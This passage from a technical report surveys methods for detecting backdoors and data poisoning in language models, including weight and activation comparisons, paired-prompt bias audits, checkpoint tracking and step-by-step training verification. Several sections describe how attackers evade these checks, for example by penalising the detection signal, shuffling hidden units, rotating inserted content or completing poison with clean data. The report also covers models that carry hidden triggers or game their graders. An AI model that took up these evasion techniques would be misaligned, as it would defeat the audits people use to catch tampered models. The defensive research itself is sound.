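|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
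| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. For fully trained models, the difference between 40 and 46 could be due to chance, but the difference for adapters is far too large. None of the six tasks contained the trigger. Comparison with the base model showed that the backdoor had raised the probability of "invalid" on ordinary tasks, though not enough to change what the model normally wrote.

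Both approaches have been shown to work on only a narrow range of backdoors. The reviewer used the weights to find 14 of 16 redirects to a new kind of address, but found none of the 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

Some attackers edit a few neurons by hand instead of fine-tuning. Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous weights in a sleeper agent made this way. If the original model were available, such an edit would be easy to locate because all the other weights would be identical. Bulut describes an audit with no original for comparison, in which two language models examined 103 unedited public models. One wrongly flagged two of them. The other wrongly flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102.

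### Reading the trigger, and hiding it

Most of these comparisons are used to find the bad behaviour, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the early layers' response to that token should have changed unusually strongly. Khilar scores every token in the vocabulary by the size of this change.

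The raw scores are almost useless. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify whatever the base already emphasised. Khilar therefore takes each token's score, subtracts the token's average score across a few clean fine-tunes, and divides by its standard deviation across those fine-tunes. After this adjustment, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

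But an attacker who knows the statistic can add it to the training objective as a penalty. Khilar tried this at several strengths, and the method never recovered the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model remained as accurate as before. This is much worse for defenders than the result for activation matching, where hiding the signal damaged the backdoor. The difference is probably because the backdoor does not need the trace that Khilar measures. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time, so an attacker can remove the trace and barely weaken the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of every penalised model, but the tester would not have known which part to trust.

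### Which comparison is hardest to evade

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several of these approaches on the same backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They planted five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model and compared each backdoored model with its base. Some methods compared weights, some compared activations on ordinary text, and one compared next-token probabilities. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and they checked how high it ranked a word that named the backdoor's behaviour. The best method, which compares weights, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

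They then tried to evade the methods. In one attack, they penalised the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. In another, they shuffled and rescaled the model's hidden units after training, which leaves every answer unchanged but makes the weights look completely different from the base model's. The table shows the results for a backdoor that makes a model bring up whales. A rank of 1 means a word about whales topped the list of 72,558.

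| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations (same decoding) | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Next-token probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

No method withstood both attacks, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods of both types. An attacker could also combine the attacks, because shuffling doesn't change a model's answers and so wouldn't undo the penalty's effect on ordinary prompts. A defender might be able to reverse the shuffle by matching each hidden unit to its counterpart in the base model, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try this. The penalty could also undermine Bulut's check, which found backdoors by detecting the same slight rise in probability on ordinary tasks.

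The study included a control that most of the other comparisons with a base model lack. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that some apparent detections were false. In the adapter version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, words about refusing ranked as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. A method for finding triggers also ranked several triggers as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, because both had learned to recognise the trigger, even though only the backdoored models had been trained to misbehave when they saw it. A tester therefore has to try each candidate trigger on the suspect model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

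The scores also depend on choosing the target words in advance, which a real auditor could not do. The backdoors made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data, so they accounted for much of what fine-tuning had changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that backdoors making up a smaller share might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes. Bulut's results also suggest this, since the reviewer found 15 of 16 backdoors when they made up 22 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4 per cent.

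## Comparing a model's behaviour across topics and groups of people

A tester with one model and no trustworthy reference can still compare the model's outputs for different customers. If it writes secure code for banks, hospitals and schools but careless code for one religious group, the tester can use its code for the other customers as a baseline. The tester can also send the same request twice and change only the customer. Trial monitors can't do this when they compare hospitals, because one hospital's patients differ from another's in many ways at once.

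### Paired prompts

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems. The model attempted each problem once with a neutral prompt and once with each of 18 descriptions of the user, which combined a nationality, gender and level of experience. It solved 67.6 per cent with the neutral prompt and 64.0 per cent when the prompt described the user as a non-binary junior developer from India.

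Most of the problems contribute nothing to that difference, because the model solved them both times or failed both times. It solved $b = 78$ problems only with the neutral prompt and $c = 40$ only with the description. With $n = 1{,}055$ problems, the difference in rates and its standard error are

$$
d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 3.6\%, \qquad
\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.0\%
$$

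The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points. If the two prompts had been used with different sets of problems, the standard error would have been 2.1 points and the interval would have included zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for this reason when two models answer the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to two versions of a prompt.

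If the description had no effect, the 118 problems with different outcomes should split about evenly. McNemar's test gives a probability (the p-value) of about 0.0007 for a split at least as uneven as 78 to 40.

Repeating or rephrasing a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. In one reading test that Miller analysed, several questions concerned the same passage, and treating them as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

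### Differences due to wording and chance

Almost any change to a prompt changes the answer somewhat. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, swapping one nationality for another changed the answers about as much as swapping a nationality for a neutral description. The changes rarely favoured the user's own country consistently.

A tester therefore needs a null distribution, and shuffling labels is one way to get it. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) collected 30.7 million programs from seven models told to act as people of various countries, genders and occupations, and measured how similar each program was to a reference solution. Country appeared to matter most in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times among programs for the same task, and the shuffled countries typically differed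 as much as the real ones. Each country had relatively few programs, which made its average unstable. Occupation had an effect beyond chance, but it was tiny and did not consistently change whether the programs worked.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight of the 18 descriptions in the Gemini experiment had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. Only the description of the Indian non-binary junior developer remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests (0.05/18, or 0.0028).

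The eight results are also not fully independent, because all 18 comparisons use the same neutral run. Every description scored below that run, which could happen if the neutral run scored slightly high by chance. With a second model, gpt-oss-120B, every description scored above the neutral prompt.

The problem grows with the number of prompt groups. Haselhorst and colleagues score 518 groups and use a z-score of 1.645 as their threshold, a value that 5 per cent of clean groups should exceed. A clean model would then have about $518 \times 0.05 \approx 26$ flagged groups. A Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value cut-off to

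$$
\frac{0.05}{518} \approx 0.0001
$$

which moves the z cut-off to about 3.7. A clean model now has at most a 5 per cent chance of a single false flag, if the scores follow a normal distribution, but a real anomaly with a z-score of 3 goes unnoticed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$
p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05
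$$

The procedure then flags that group and all those ranked before it. If ten of the 518 groups had z-scores above 3.2, it would flag all ten, even if none reached 3.7. It limits the expected share of flags that are false to 5 per cent, which makes it useful to an auditor who can investigate several leads.

Both corrections work only if the tester counts every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies them to all the comparisons in an analysis, including those a user might prefer not to report.

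### Political topics and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known audit of this kind is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 50 programming tasks. It ran the published weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. Some prompts included a customer for the code, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", although this was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, including one with no customer, and sent each task five times with every wording, which produced 250 replies per wording and 30,250 in all.

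Another AI model graded the code for security. A person graded 85 of the replies as a check, and the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. But the check covered fewer than one reply per wording, which was too few to show whether the grader was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike's article gives few of the rates. The Washington Post had published others in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them.

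| Customer in the prompt | Insecure code | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post |

CrowdStrike compares 27.2 per cent with 19 per cent and describes the rise as almost 50 per cent. But the prompt behind the higher figure mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet, while the other mentions neither. If the newspaper's figures come from the same experiment, the fairer comparison is with 22.8 per cent, and mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 percentage points rather than 8.2.

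Treating the 250 replies to each wording as independent gives a confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.6 points for the larger difference and −3.2 to 12.0 for the smaller one. The larger difference has a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 120 comparisons with the neutral wording. These intervals are rough. Pairing the replies by task could narrow them, but they could also widen if the wording affected some tasks much more than others.

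CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. Results pooled over several kinds of customer could support this much better than results from a single prompt wording. But CrowdStrike does not publish the pooled rates or mention correcting for multiple comparisons. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that the company picked out its most striking results.

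The refusals are much clearer evidence that the model treats some groups differently. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help. Refusals also complicate the comparison of code, because the tasks the model accepted may not be typical of all 50. It refused 61 per cent of requests for Islamic State, according to The Decoder's *deepseek outputs weaker code on falun gong tibet and taiwan queries*.

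These results do not show that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names. Those associations could then have affected the code it writes, which would be an example of emergent misalignment, where narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike has no evidence from DeepSeek's training to confirm this.

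Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, nevertheless said that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren shares the concern about Chinese models but replies that the technical findings do not entirely justify LaHood's claim.

### How many replies a comparison needs

Suppose that a tester wants to detect a rise in insecure code from 19 to 27 per cent. With a two-sided cut-off of 0.05 and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the usual formula for two independent groups gives

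$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.27 \times 0.73)}{(0.27 - 0.19)^2} \approx 430
$$

replies in each group. With the 250 that CrowdStrike collected per wording, the power is about 57 per cent. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,050 replies, and a rise from 22.8 to 27.2 per cent would need about 1,500 even without a correction.

Repeating the same tasks only partly substitutes for writing new ones. Miller's version of the formula separates the randomness in a model's answers from the variation between questions, and repetition reduces only the randomness. Fifty tasks are still a small sample of the programs people request, even if the model writes each program many times.

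Large effects need far fewer replies to detect. If a trigger raised the rate of insecure code from 19 to 90 per cent, fewer than ten replies per group would be enough.

### Topic censorship and differences between nationalities

Haselhorst and colleagues also used activation matching to look for censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, the latter much smaller than R1. One of their 518 prompt groups concerned politically sensitive topics in China. On Qwen2.5, this group's z-score was 5.0 with one measure of difference and 4.3 with the other, both above even the corrected cut-off of 3.7.

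DeepSeek's scores were only 0.9 and 1.8. The second exceeds 1.645, but about 26 groups would do so by chance, and neither of the two groups relevant to censorship ranked in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the signal as modest on both models, but DeepSeek's could easily be due to chance.

Haselhorst and colleagues state that their comparison cannot distinguish an intentionally installed behaviour from any other effect of Qwen's later training, so even the Qwen2.5 result does not show intent. A similar comparison between Llama 2 models found no unusual difference on the Chinese topics, which suggests that something specific to Qwen's training caused the result. That could be a deliberate rule against discussing certain subjects, or a side effect of training examples chosen for other reasons.

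Models from different countries can also share a bias that no developer seems to have wanted. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Swaps between two neutral countries, used as the null comparison, showed no bias beyond chance. But the models were somewhat more willing to help reduce the power of people from the United States or its allies than of people from China or its allies. The bias had the same direction in American and Chinese models, although the raw refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points.

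Somebody who tested only one American model might have taken this for sabotage. The difference was real but showed no sign of foul play, like the one at the stroke trial site whose patients were unusually old and sick. Before accusing a developer, an investigator could easily run the same paired prompts on a few unrelated models.

### Poisoning confined to one task

Sometimes the task itself is the trigger. A poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a short poem and behave normally otherwise. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method for finding such a task without knowing in advance which one it is or what the attacker inserted. The method compares tasks with one another, but it also needs the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned.

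First, the tester gives both models prompts from 141 kinds of task, such as summarising a dialogue. The base model starts an answer, and the tester uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The three tasks with the largest average differences go on to the second stage. The poisoned task was in the top three for 73 of 108 poisoned Llama models but ranked first for only 12, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions.

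The tester then collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that the base model never used. If one appears in at least 60 per cent of the suspect model's answers, the method flags it and reports the task.

Each poisoned model was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the misses were models on which the attack had failed. Only 53 of the Llama models included the attacker's content in at least 60 per cent of their answers, and the method identified the correct task for 45 of those. Sun and colleagues also tried Microsoft's scanner on 18 task-poisoned models, and it flagged none of them because there was no trigger string to reconstruct.

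Testing fewer tasks greatly reduced the false alarms. This table compares the two approaches on the same set of generated answers.

| Tasks tested for repeated phrases | Correct task reported, of 108 poisoned models | Clean models flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The three that changed most | 55 | 1 |
| All 141 | 16 | 21 |

A small error rate per task can explain the 21 false alarms. If each task has a probability $f$ of a false alarm and the tasks are independent, the chance of flagging a clean model is $1-(1-f)^{141}$. This chance reaches 70 per cent when $f$ is 0.85 per cent. With three tasks, the same $f$ would flag about 2.5 per cent of clean models, close to the one in 30 observed. Thirty models are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one false alarm is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 per cent.

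The false alarm came from a clean model that had picked up the phrase "make sure" while learning to summarise dialogues. The method cannot distinguish a harmless habit like this from inserted content without information about what the model's fine-tuning covered.

The list of tasks matters just as much. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. When the harmless training covered 40 or 100 tasks from the list, the method named the correct task for at most two of 12 models, compared with eight when it covered 20, because the ordinary changes hid the poisoned task. An attacker can also vary the inserted content. One attack rotated among five names for the same thing, so no single name appeared often enough to be flagged.

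### Which triggers these comparisons can find

Comparisons within a model suit triggers that a tester can list, such as topics, names, languages and users' declared roles. The list need not include the exact trigger if the backdoor also responds to related prompts, as the one for Joe Biden did to the names of other presidents. A narrow backdoor may not respond to related prompts. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly favour one politician, and auditors who did not know which politician could hardly tell them from normal models.

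A tester can easily list languages to compare, but models often behave differently across languages for reasons other than a backdoor. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused much more often in some languages than in others, and that which languages these were varied from model to model. A tester would need to see a large effect, or one confined to a particular kind of request, before suspecting a backdoor.

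Testing combinations takes many more replies. A backdoor might require a certain topic, language and role together, and 100 topics, 20 languages and 20 roles make 40,000 combinations. Detecting a very strong effect takes about ten replies per combination, or 400,000 in total. The total rises to about 17 million if the tester wants to detect a rise from 19 to 27 per cent, which takes 430 replies per combination before any correction.

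Comparing groups of ordinary prompts can't detect a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, unless the backdoor also responds to fragments of that string. Ordinary prompts don't contain the string, so the model behaves normally in every group, however the tester sorts the prompts.

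## Comparing successive checkpoints during training

A developer who kept checkpoints during training can also compare them with each other. If one checkpoint is clean and the next has a backdoor, the backdoor appeared between them, and the developer can look up which data the model was trained on in that interval. This works only if the developer can distinguish a new backdoor from the other changes that training causes.

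### What to measure

Training software already logs the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a language model, it is the average surprise at each next token:

$$
\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})
$$

A developer can also calculate each checkpoint's loss on a fixed set of texts, such as all the examples from one supplier. If the loss falls much faster on that supplier's examples than on other suppliers' examples, that supplier's examples are worth inspecting more closely.

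Another option is to give every checkpoint the same prompts and compare the distributions of answers. Souly and colleagues observed their backdoors forming this way, but only with prompts that contained the triggers.

Measuring the distance between the weights of successive checkpoints, $\lVert W_t - W_{t-1} \rVert$, requires no prompts, but the distance depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Khilar found that a test based on weight changes wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Developers often vary the learning rate during training, so they would need a similar correction when comparing checkpoints.

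The size of a weight change is weak evidence of its purpose. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests with models fine-tuned on harmless tasks. The size of the weight change separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.71. The paper's method, which compares the direction of the change with the directions of known harmful and harmless fine-tunes, reached 0.91. But it scored 0.23 on backdoored models, meaning it tended to rate them as less suspicious than clean ones. Adding examples of the same backdoor attack to the known cases raised this to 0.72, but a developer facing a new attack would have no such examples.

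### Jumps in ordinary training

A poisoned batch might make the loss jump, but so does a lot of ordinary training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the training of six language models at a university in Abu Dhabi. To find spikes, the team compared the loss at each step, $y_t$, with the median of recent losses, $m_t$:

$$
z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_t}
$$

Here $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their medians, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so earlier spikes do not widen the normal range much. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5.

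| Model (parameters) | Training steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on abandoned branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 |

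If the losses followed a normal distribution, 1.1 million steps would produce a $z_t$ above 5 about 0.3 times, but the 7-billion-parameter model had 403 spikes in its final history alone. The K2 team suspects that spikes continued late into training because most runs kept the learning rate at its peak. Planned changes also cause jumps. The largest model's average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 when it moved to a new data mixture.

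A loss spike can depend on the state of the model as well as the data, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the latest batch was bad. Near step 199,500 of the largest model's first phase, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the latest checkpoint, and the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that got that far. When they restarted from 3,500 steps earlier, the model passed the same point without a spike, although others soon followed. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that feeding the same batches to a different checkpoint did not reproduce a spike.

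Poison may also cause no visible jump in the loss. The largest K2 model was trained on about 4,000 sequences per step. If one were a poisoned document so strange that its loss was 10, while the others averaged 0.9, the average loss for that step would rise by about 0.002. This model's loss normally fluctuated by about 0.012, so the document would add only 0.2 to $z_t$. A developer would have to track the loss on particular data sources to have any chance of noticing the document.

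### Repeating a training step

An auditor can repeat the training and check that it gives the same result, which avoids having to decide which jumps are normal. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this one step at a time, in a procedure called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The procedure is designed to catch a dishonest trainer, such as an employee who secretly adds poisoned examples.

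1. The trainer starts from a checkpoint that the auditor also has, trains on one batch, and hands over the new weights. The trainer also declares the recipe, including the batch, the learning rate and the random seeds.
2. The auditor loads the same starting checkpoint and repeats the step with the declared recipe, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
3. The auditor measures the distance between their version of those layers and the trainer's.
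4. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the auditor rejects the step.

Checking only the last layers is enough because each training step calculates every weight update from the same starting weights, so the change to the last layer is the same whether or not the earlier layers also change. In some cases the check took a third as long as the training step.

In symbols, the auditor accepts the step if

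$$
\left\lVert W^{\text{auditor}}_{t+1} - W^{\text{trainer}}_{t+1} \right\rVert_2 < \epsilon
$$

where both sets of weights cover only the repeated layers. Honest repetitions also differ slightly, because of rounding and other randomness. The auditor therefore repeats honest steps several times to obtain a null distribution of distances, and sets $\epsilon$ at a high quantile of it. The test tolerates harmless jumps in the loss, because a clean batch that makes the trainer's loss jump does the same to the auditor's.

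Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, checking the last layer alone revealed a clear difference once 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50 per cent. This gap is serious because, at 10 per cent, the model already refused 56 per cent of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 8 per cent of those without it. Checking a few more layers made the poison easier to detect. The test also detected when trainers secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting.

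An auditor can save effort by checking a random sample of steps. If the auditor checks one step in a hundred and the trainer poisons 100 steps, the chance of checking at least one poisoned step is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Checking more steps produces more false alarms. With the rejection threshold $\epsilon$ set at the 99th percentile of honest distances, an auditor who checked all 1.1 million steps of a run would reject about 11,000 honest ones.

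The procedure requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it suits full fine-tuning better than adapters. It became less reliable when the auditor repeated several steps at once, because the auditor's frozen early layers then differed more from the trainer's, which kept updating.

Most importantly, the test checks only whether the trainer followed the declared recipe. If an outsider has slipped poisoned pages into the declared data, an honest trainer and an honest auditor will train on the same poisoned data and get the same weights. A model trained on data containing Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would therefore pass. To detect the poisoning, the auditor would still have to examine the data or the model's behaviour.

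### A signal before the backdoor works

In one experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues could measure a backdoor before it worked reliably. While installing their Harry Potter backdoor, they applied activation matching at different points in training. This method compares a suspect model with a reference trained to imitate its normal behaviour. Installing a backdoor of this kind took a few hundred training steps. The z-score for ordinary prompts about Harry Potter passed 1.645 within the first few dozen, when the backdoor was still unstable and often activated on prompts that should not have triggered it. The score kept rising until the backdoor worked reliably.

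This is encouraging for developers, who could stop training at that point. But the experiment covers only one backdoor, and the researchers knew which of their 518 prompt groups to follow. Some groups in a clean model would also exceed 1.645 by chance, so a developer without that knowledge would not have singled out the Harry Potter group so early. Ordinary tests might also have caught the misfiring backdoor.

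Another explanation for the early signal is that the training data included normal answers to prompts that resembled the trigger. Learning those answers could have changed how the model processed Harry Potter prompts, with or without a backdoor. Tracking a control model across checkpoints, trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers, would show whether the signal appears without a backdoor.

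### When clean data complete the backdoor

A checkpoint can also look clean because the model has not yet been trained on the data the poison needs to work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but they carried a faint statistical trace of the instruction. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

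After training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the model responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts from "Michael" and to none of the others. The clean lists were written without the instruction, for prompts that did not mention Michael. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

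Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists teach the model what to associate with German. In the poisoned data, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the better clue. In a simplified model of this process, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

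$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}
$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and $q$ equal to 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions likewise left the model answering only in English.

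The effect also occurred when the poisoned examples showed a more worrying behaviour, an assistant gaming how its work was graded under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt. When the poisoned examples made up 20 per cent of the data and ordinary answers the rest, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed near the original model's 4.3 per cent.

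A developer who trains a test model on one supplier's data and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the data are safe. The same may apply to checkpoints. If a model is trained on the poisoned data first and the clean data later, the checkpoint between them could look clean, and the developer might blame the supplier of the clean data for the backdoor. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data from the start.

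Their successful mixture also had a smaller share of poison than Seddik and colleagues tested. The poisoned lists made up 4.8 per cent of the data, so an average batch contained less than half the 10 per cent at which Proof-of-Training-Steps began to work. The effect still needed enough poison, since 400 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones produced no German at the same batch size.

Other unwanted behaviours can appear late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment by saving checkpoints every few steps while models learned to write insecure code. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the broader misalignment appeared. Developers could have avoided most of the harm by stopping training earlier, but only if they had tested for misalignment at the later checkpoints too. Measuring models'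 internal representations may not give a reliable warning, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible jump in them that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Because a backdoor can appear at any point, a developer will want to test many checkpoints. Each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. With 20 independent tests of a clean model and a cut-off of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one is

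$$
1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64
$$

If each of the 70 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter K2 model were given an independent test at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97 per cent. The real chance is lower because successive checkpoints resemble one another, so their test results are correlated.

A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would lower the cut-off for each test to 0.25 per cent. But the developer has to decide on the number of tests in advance, and cannot collect more answers when a result looks borderline.

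A sequential test allows the tester to look after every answer and stop at any time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a version based on betting. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that a new model behaves differently from an old one. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers $b$ (old) and $b'$ (new), for example for toxicity. The stake $K$ then changes as follows:

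$$
K_t = K_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}
$$

The function $\phi$ is the betting strategy, which a small neural network learns from earlier answers. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is separate from the cut-off in Proof-of-Training-Steps, and setting $\epsilon$ to zero means any change in the scores counts. If the model has not changed, the bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average. A stake that starts at 1 then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent, however often they check.

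Suppose $\phi$ is −0.4 for a toxic answer and 0 for any other. The stake grows by 40 per cent whenever only the new model gives a toxic answer, and shrinks by 40 per cent whenever only the old one does. If the old model gives toxic answers to 10 per cent of prompts and the new one to 30 per cent, independently of each other, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 55 prompts.

A developer who wants to ignore small differences can make $\epsilon$ positive. The test then subtracts $\epsilon$ from the return on every bet, so betting on changes within the tolerance is not profitable on average. With $\epsilon$ at 0.03, the example would take about 120 prompts.

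Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and tested ten checkpoints of each. Using up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the least changed Llama 3 checkpoints in almost 80 per cent of runs. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent when they compared unchanged models with themselves.

The guarantee covers only one comparison, however long it runs. A developer with 20 checkpoints could start a new bet for each and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 400. Or they could carry one stake through all of training and keep the threshold at 20, but losses at the early, clean checkpoints would delay a later detection. Neither approach detects a backdoor that the prompts never trigger.

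### Who has the checkpoints

Developers have only the checkpoints they chose to keep, and an outside auditor has only what the developer hands over. That history may be incomplete even if everyone is honest. During the first phase of training the largest K2 model, more spikes occurred on branches the team abandoned than in the history that led to the final model. An auditor who received only the final history would not see the spikes on the abandoned branches.

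A regulator without training checkpoints can still compare successive public versions of a model. The betting test needs only answers from the approved version and the current one, so the regulator can run it through the company's servers. The test can show that behaviour has changed since approval, but the approved version may already have had a backdoor.

People who download a fine-tuned model usually have even fewer checkpoints to compare, and may have only the base model and the finished one. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B alone. Their method finds the directions in which the weights changed most between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and flags prompts that produce unusual activations along them. In nine settings, it caught 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than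 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Like Anthropic's probe, it cannot detect a backdoor until somebody sends the trigger.

*K2-Horizon* is a rare exception. The team released 380 checkpoints of its six models, along with training data, logs and code. But the largest model has only 68 public checkpoints to cover 450,000 pretraining steps and all later stages, so they are at least 6,600 steps apart on average. Proof-of-Training-Steps requires the weights before and after a single step, so an outsider would have to rerun thousands of steps of a 375-billion-parameter model to get from one public checkpoint to the next.

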